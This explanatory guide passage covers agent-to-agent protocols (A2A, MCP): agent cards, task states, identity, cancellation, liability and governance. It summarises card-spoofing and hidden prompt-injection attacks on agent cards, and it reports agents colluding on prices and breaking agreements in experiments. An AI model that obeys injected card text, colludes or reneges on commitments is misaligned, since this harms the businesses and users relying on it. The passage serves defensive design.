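1. The shop's agent downloads the carrier's Agent Card, a short file at a fixed address on the carrier's website. It could also find the card in a catalogue.
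2. The card gives the agent's name and skills, with keywords and examples, and lists the types of connection it accepts. The shop's agent decides whether the skills cover its job and picks the first connection it can use.
3. The card also states which credentials the carrier requires. The shop obtains them outside A2A, for example by opening an account, and its agent sends them with every request. The carrier's system must check them each time.
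4. The shop's agent sends a message describing the job. The carrier's agent opens a task and gives it a unique identifier.
5. The task moves from "submitted" to "working". If the carrier's agent needs to know which loading bay to use, it changes the state to "input required". If someone has to approve a step, it changes the state to "authorization required".
6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it succeeds, the shop's agent receives an output, here a booking confirmation. A finished task accepts no more messages, so changing the delivery means opening a new one.

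Requests for approval can pass up a chain of agents. If the shop's agent is working for an interior designer's agent, it can put its task on hold and pass the request up to the designer's agent. The credentials should then go directly to the agent that needs them, because any agent that relayed them could read them.

The shop's agent sees the state and output of the task, but not the carrier's model, tools or plan. This protects trade secrets and lets very different software work together. It also means that a "completed" status is only the carrier's own report, and the protocol does not check that a truck will arrive.

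Messages can also get lost when an agent disconnects and reconnects, so the A2A specification forbids relying on them to deliver critical information. After reconnecting, an agent can request the current state of the task. TCAS units deal with the same problem by repeating their coordination messages every second.

### Tools, governance and adoption

To book the truck, the carrier's agent has to read and change the company's timetable. For this step, MCP standardizes how a tool describes what it does, how an agent sends it input, and how the tool returns the result. Much of the recent work on MCP concerns permissions. Auth0 (2026), a company that sells identity software, reports that the November 2025 version added explicit user consent before an application installs or runs a local MCP server. According to the Model Context Protocol project, a later extension lets a company grant access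 to MCP servers centrally, through the system that already manages its employees' logins.

*The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the July 2026 version as the protocol's largest revision since launch. The new version requires software to check which login service issued a reply. The Agentic AI Foundation expects this check to prevent attacks that make an application confuse one login service with another.

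Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. On 17 August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that already hosted MCP, which Anthropic had created in 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation now oversees both standards, but each has its own technical team.

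More than 150 organisations support A2A, and about 25,000 programmers have bookmarked its specification on the code-sharing site GitHub. MCP's central registry of servers launched in September 2025 and grew to almost 2,000 entries within about two months, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025). These figures measure interest and supply, not how many tasks the agents of different companies exchange or how many of those tasks go wrong.

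### What A2A leaves to each company

A2A leaves many of a central controller's functions optional or doesn't cover them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, proposed shared systems that could provide several of them:

| Function | In A2A 1.0 | Proposed by Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | A card may name a company and carry a signature, but neither is compulsory | A link to a legally responsible person or company, and an ID for each running copy of an agent |
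| Announcing intended actions | Task states, but no plan | Commitments that a contract or program enforces |
| Priority and tie-breaks | No standard rule | Messages through which agents negotiate rules |
| Limits on volume | Each agent should set its own | Separate channels for agents, where a service can apply special rules |
| Incident reporting | Each agent should keep security logs | A system that takes reports from people and agents |
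| Stopping | A request to cancel one task, which may fail | Closing the agents' channel, and reversing some actions |

A signature on a card shows that the holder of a certain key approved the card and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not establish who is responsible for the agent. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes two attacks identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that the work goes to the attacker. A client that checks the signature against the real company's key would notice the change. In the other, the attacker hides instructions for the client's language model in the card's descriptions. A valid signature does not prevent this, because an attacker can sign a malicious card too, so the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the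 key.

An aircraft's transponder address is unique worldwide, but an agent's access token usually identifies it only to the service that accepts the token. Chan and colleagues point out that such tokens cannot link an agent's behaviour at one company to its behaviour at another, or connect helper agents to the agent that created them. Harm caused by one agent at five companies may therefore look like five unrelated incidents.

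Volume limits also depend on identity, since a customer can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. Chan and colleagues cite a man accused of defrauding Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them from many fake accounts.

If two shops' agents request the last truck in the same second, A2A gives each request its own task, and the carrier decides who gets the truck. This works because one company owns the truck. When no single company controls a resource, such as the airspace drones share, the participants need a common rule for deciding who gets it, and A2A has none. Developers could add a priority marker as an extension, but agents that don't support an optional extension should ignore it, so one agent could act as if it had priority while the other ignored the marker.

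### Cancelling, reversing and reporting

A2A's closest equivalent to a stop signal is a request to cancel a task. The carrier's agent should try to comply, but the specification does not guarantee success, because the task may have finished or reached a stage where the agent cannot cancel it. Cancelling the shop's task also does not automatically cancel work that the carrier's agent has passed on, such as a reservation with a ferry company's agent. The specification describes how agents pass requests for approval up a chain, but it has no rule for passing cancellations down.

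Before acting on a cancellation, an agent must check that the caller has access to that task. AGNTCY, a project that builds an identity system for use with A2A, adds in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that the check must come before any lookup that could reveal whether the task exists. These rules stop strangers from cancelling other people's tasks or finding out about them. However, A2A has no separate way for an outsider who notices a dangerous task to raise an alarm.

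Separate channels for agents would give services a broader way to stop them. If a harmful message spread from agent to agent, a service could close the agents' channel and leave its ordinary website open to people. That would not stop agents that use the website as a person would. In early 2025, Chan and colleagues noted that agents still had difficulty with websites made for people, and suggested introducing the channels before that changed. Agents have since become much better at using these sites, so services now have to offer some advantage, such as faster access, to keep agents in the separate channel.

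Some actions can also be reversed, as when a bank cancels a fraudulent payment. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make agents' owners careless, because the service that reverses the action would bear the cost of their mistakes. They suggest insurance in which the owner still pays part of each loss. Agent IDs are harder to introduce than a system for reversing actions, because an ID is useful only when other companies recognize it, while a company can benefit from reversing its own agents' actions even if no other company adopts the system.

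Developers could learn from incident reports about harm they would otherwise miss, since the company that runs one agent may never see what its messages do to another company's agent. Chan and colleagues want agents as well as people to be able to file these reports. They suggest keeping reports confidential, as aviation does, so that companies are less afraid of damaging their reputations. But agents could flood the system with convincing false reports, so it would need filters and perhaps proof of who is reporting.

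### Official work on agent identity

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on identity for AI agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments by 2 April.

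NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Responses to a separate request for information on agent security were due by 9 March.

The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. On 10 November, the programme for Galluzzo's conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the demonstration project as planned. The centre builds example designs from commercially available products, so the project could show companies how to identify their agents but would not by itself require them to.

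### Objections to common identities and registries

A shared registry is a single service that can fail or that an attacker can corrupt. A2A partly avoids this because each company publishes its own card, so an outage at the carrier does not hide any other company's agent. Agents can also save a copy of a card for a while, which helps them continue through a short outage, but the copy may be out of date after the carrier changes its address or replaces a stolen key. Without a standard registry, Ghumare notes, a company that runs many agents has to build or buy its own index to find suitable partners.

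Identification also reduces privacy. People may need anonymity to report wrongdoing or to protect themselves from harassment, and a leaked log of agents' activity could show criminals whom to target. Chan and colleagues argue that counterparties do not always need a name. A credential could show only that a real person is responsible for the agent, or a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary would then be a target for thieves, and someone would have to decide who may see the names. For low-risk tasks, it may be better not to collect names.

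A successful standard can also entrench the companies behind it. Large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce, were the founding members of the A2A project at the Linux Foundation. A dominant company could design its identity system to reject competitors' credentials, and a business that depends on advertising might prefer a protocol that makes ads hard to block. Foundation governance makes it harder for one company to change the rules alone. MCP also now guarantees at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed.

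A standard can be hard to replace even when everyone wants to improve it, because nobody gains much by switching first. The protocol that directs internet traffic between networks lets any network claim, without proof, to have a route to another. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt a version that checks these claims. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the message format in ways that older software could not read, and the official JavaScript toolkit took four months to catch up. Such changes will become harder as more companies depend on A2A.

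Criminals can refuse to identify their agents. But if enough legitimate services reject unidentified agents, remaining unidentified becomes a disadvantage, much as browser warnings discourage people from using insecure websites. This works only when the criminal needs something from a service that checks identity. It does not prevent an agent from phoning people to deceive them, and criminals can steal valid credentials. Common identities would probably do more to make ordinary companies accountable than to stop determined criminals.

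### Why a message format cannot enforce a promise

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among agents into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, which is unwanted cooperation such as price fixing. Better messaging mainly helps with miscoordination. It may do little to resolve conflict, and it can make collusion easier, as the private channel did for the competing sellers' agents in Anthropic's experiment.

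The delivery example shows why announcing an action is not enough. Suppose the carrier accepts the shop's job for $500, and then another customer offers $650 for the same truck. If the costs are the same, the carrier gains $150 by letting the shop down. A2A can carry the promise accurately and leave the shop with a record of it, but the $150 is still there to be gained. The carrier has a financial reason to keep the promise only if:

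penalty × probability of having to pay it > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose the carrier would gain $150 by breaking its promise. If it is certain to lose a $200 deposit held by a third party, breaking the promise leaves it $50 worse off. If the shop can prove only half of such breaches, the expected penalty falls to $100, and the deposit would have to be more than $300 to deter the carrier. Without a lasting identity, a carrier that left no deposit could change its name and avoid the penalty. A common identity therefore makes a penalty more likely to be paid, but a contract or the law has to impose it.

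A program can hold the deposit and release it automatically, but it needs reliable information on whether the truck arrived. Building the commitment into the carrier's agent is less safe because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an owner can escape such a commitment by shutting the agent down.

Certification could show before the deal whether an agent is likely to keep its promises. A certifier might test this by offering the agent a better price after it has made a promise. The test would be useful because agents in the supply-contract experiments often broke agreements that their partners had kept. The certificate would have to apply to the particular copy that the shop deals with, since an owner can give another copy of the same model different instructions or tools. It would also need an expiry date and a way to withdraw it. Even then, a test of one agent would not show how it behaves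 among others, and Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation.

The certifier has to be trustworthy too. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, perhaps because dishonest sites had more to gain from certification. Certifiers of agents would therefore need outside supervision, and probably some liability for certificates they issue without checking.

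If the tables don't arrive, the shop can use the agents' identities to work out whom to approach, but not who has to pay. The carrier's agent may have misread the date, the ferry company's agent may have moved the reservation, and the shop's own agent may have described the job badly. Hammond and colleagues list liability for harm that no single AI system caused as a problem that still needs work. Companies that trade regularly can settle liability in a contract, but the companies behind two agents that have just found each other through a card may not have one. A registry could require every member to accept common liability terms before listing its agents, much as drone suppliers sign a governance agreement before they join the network.
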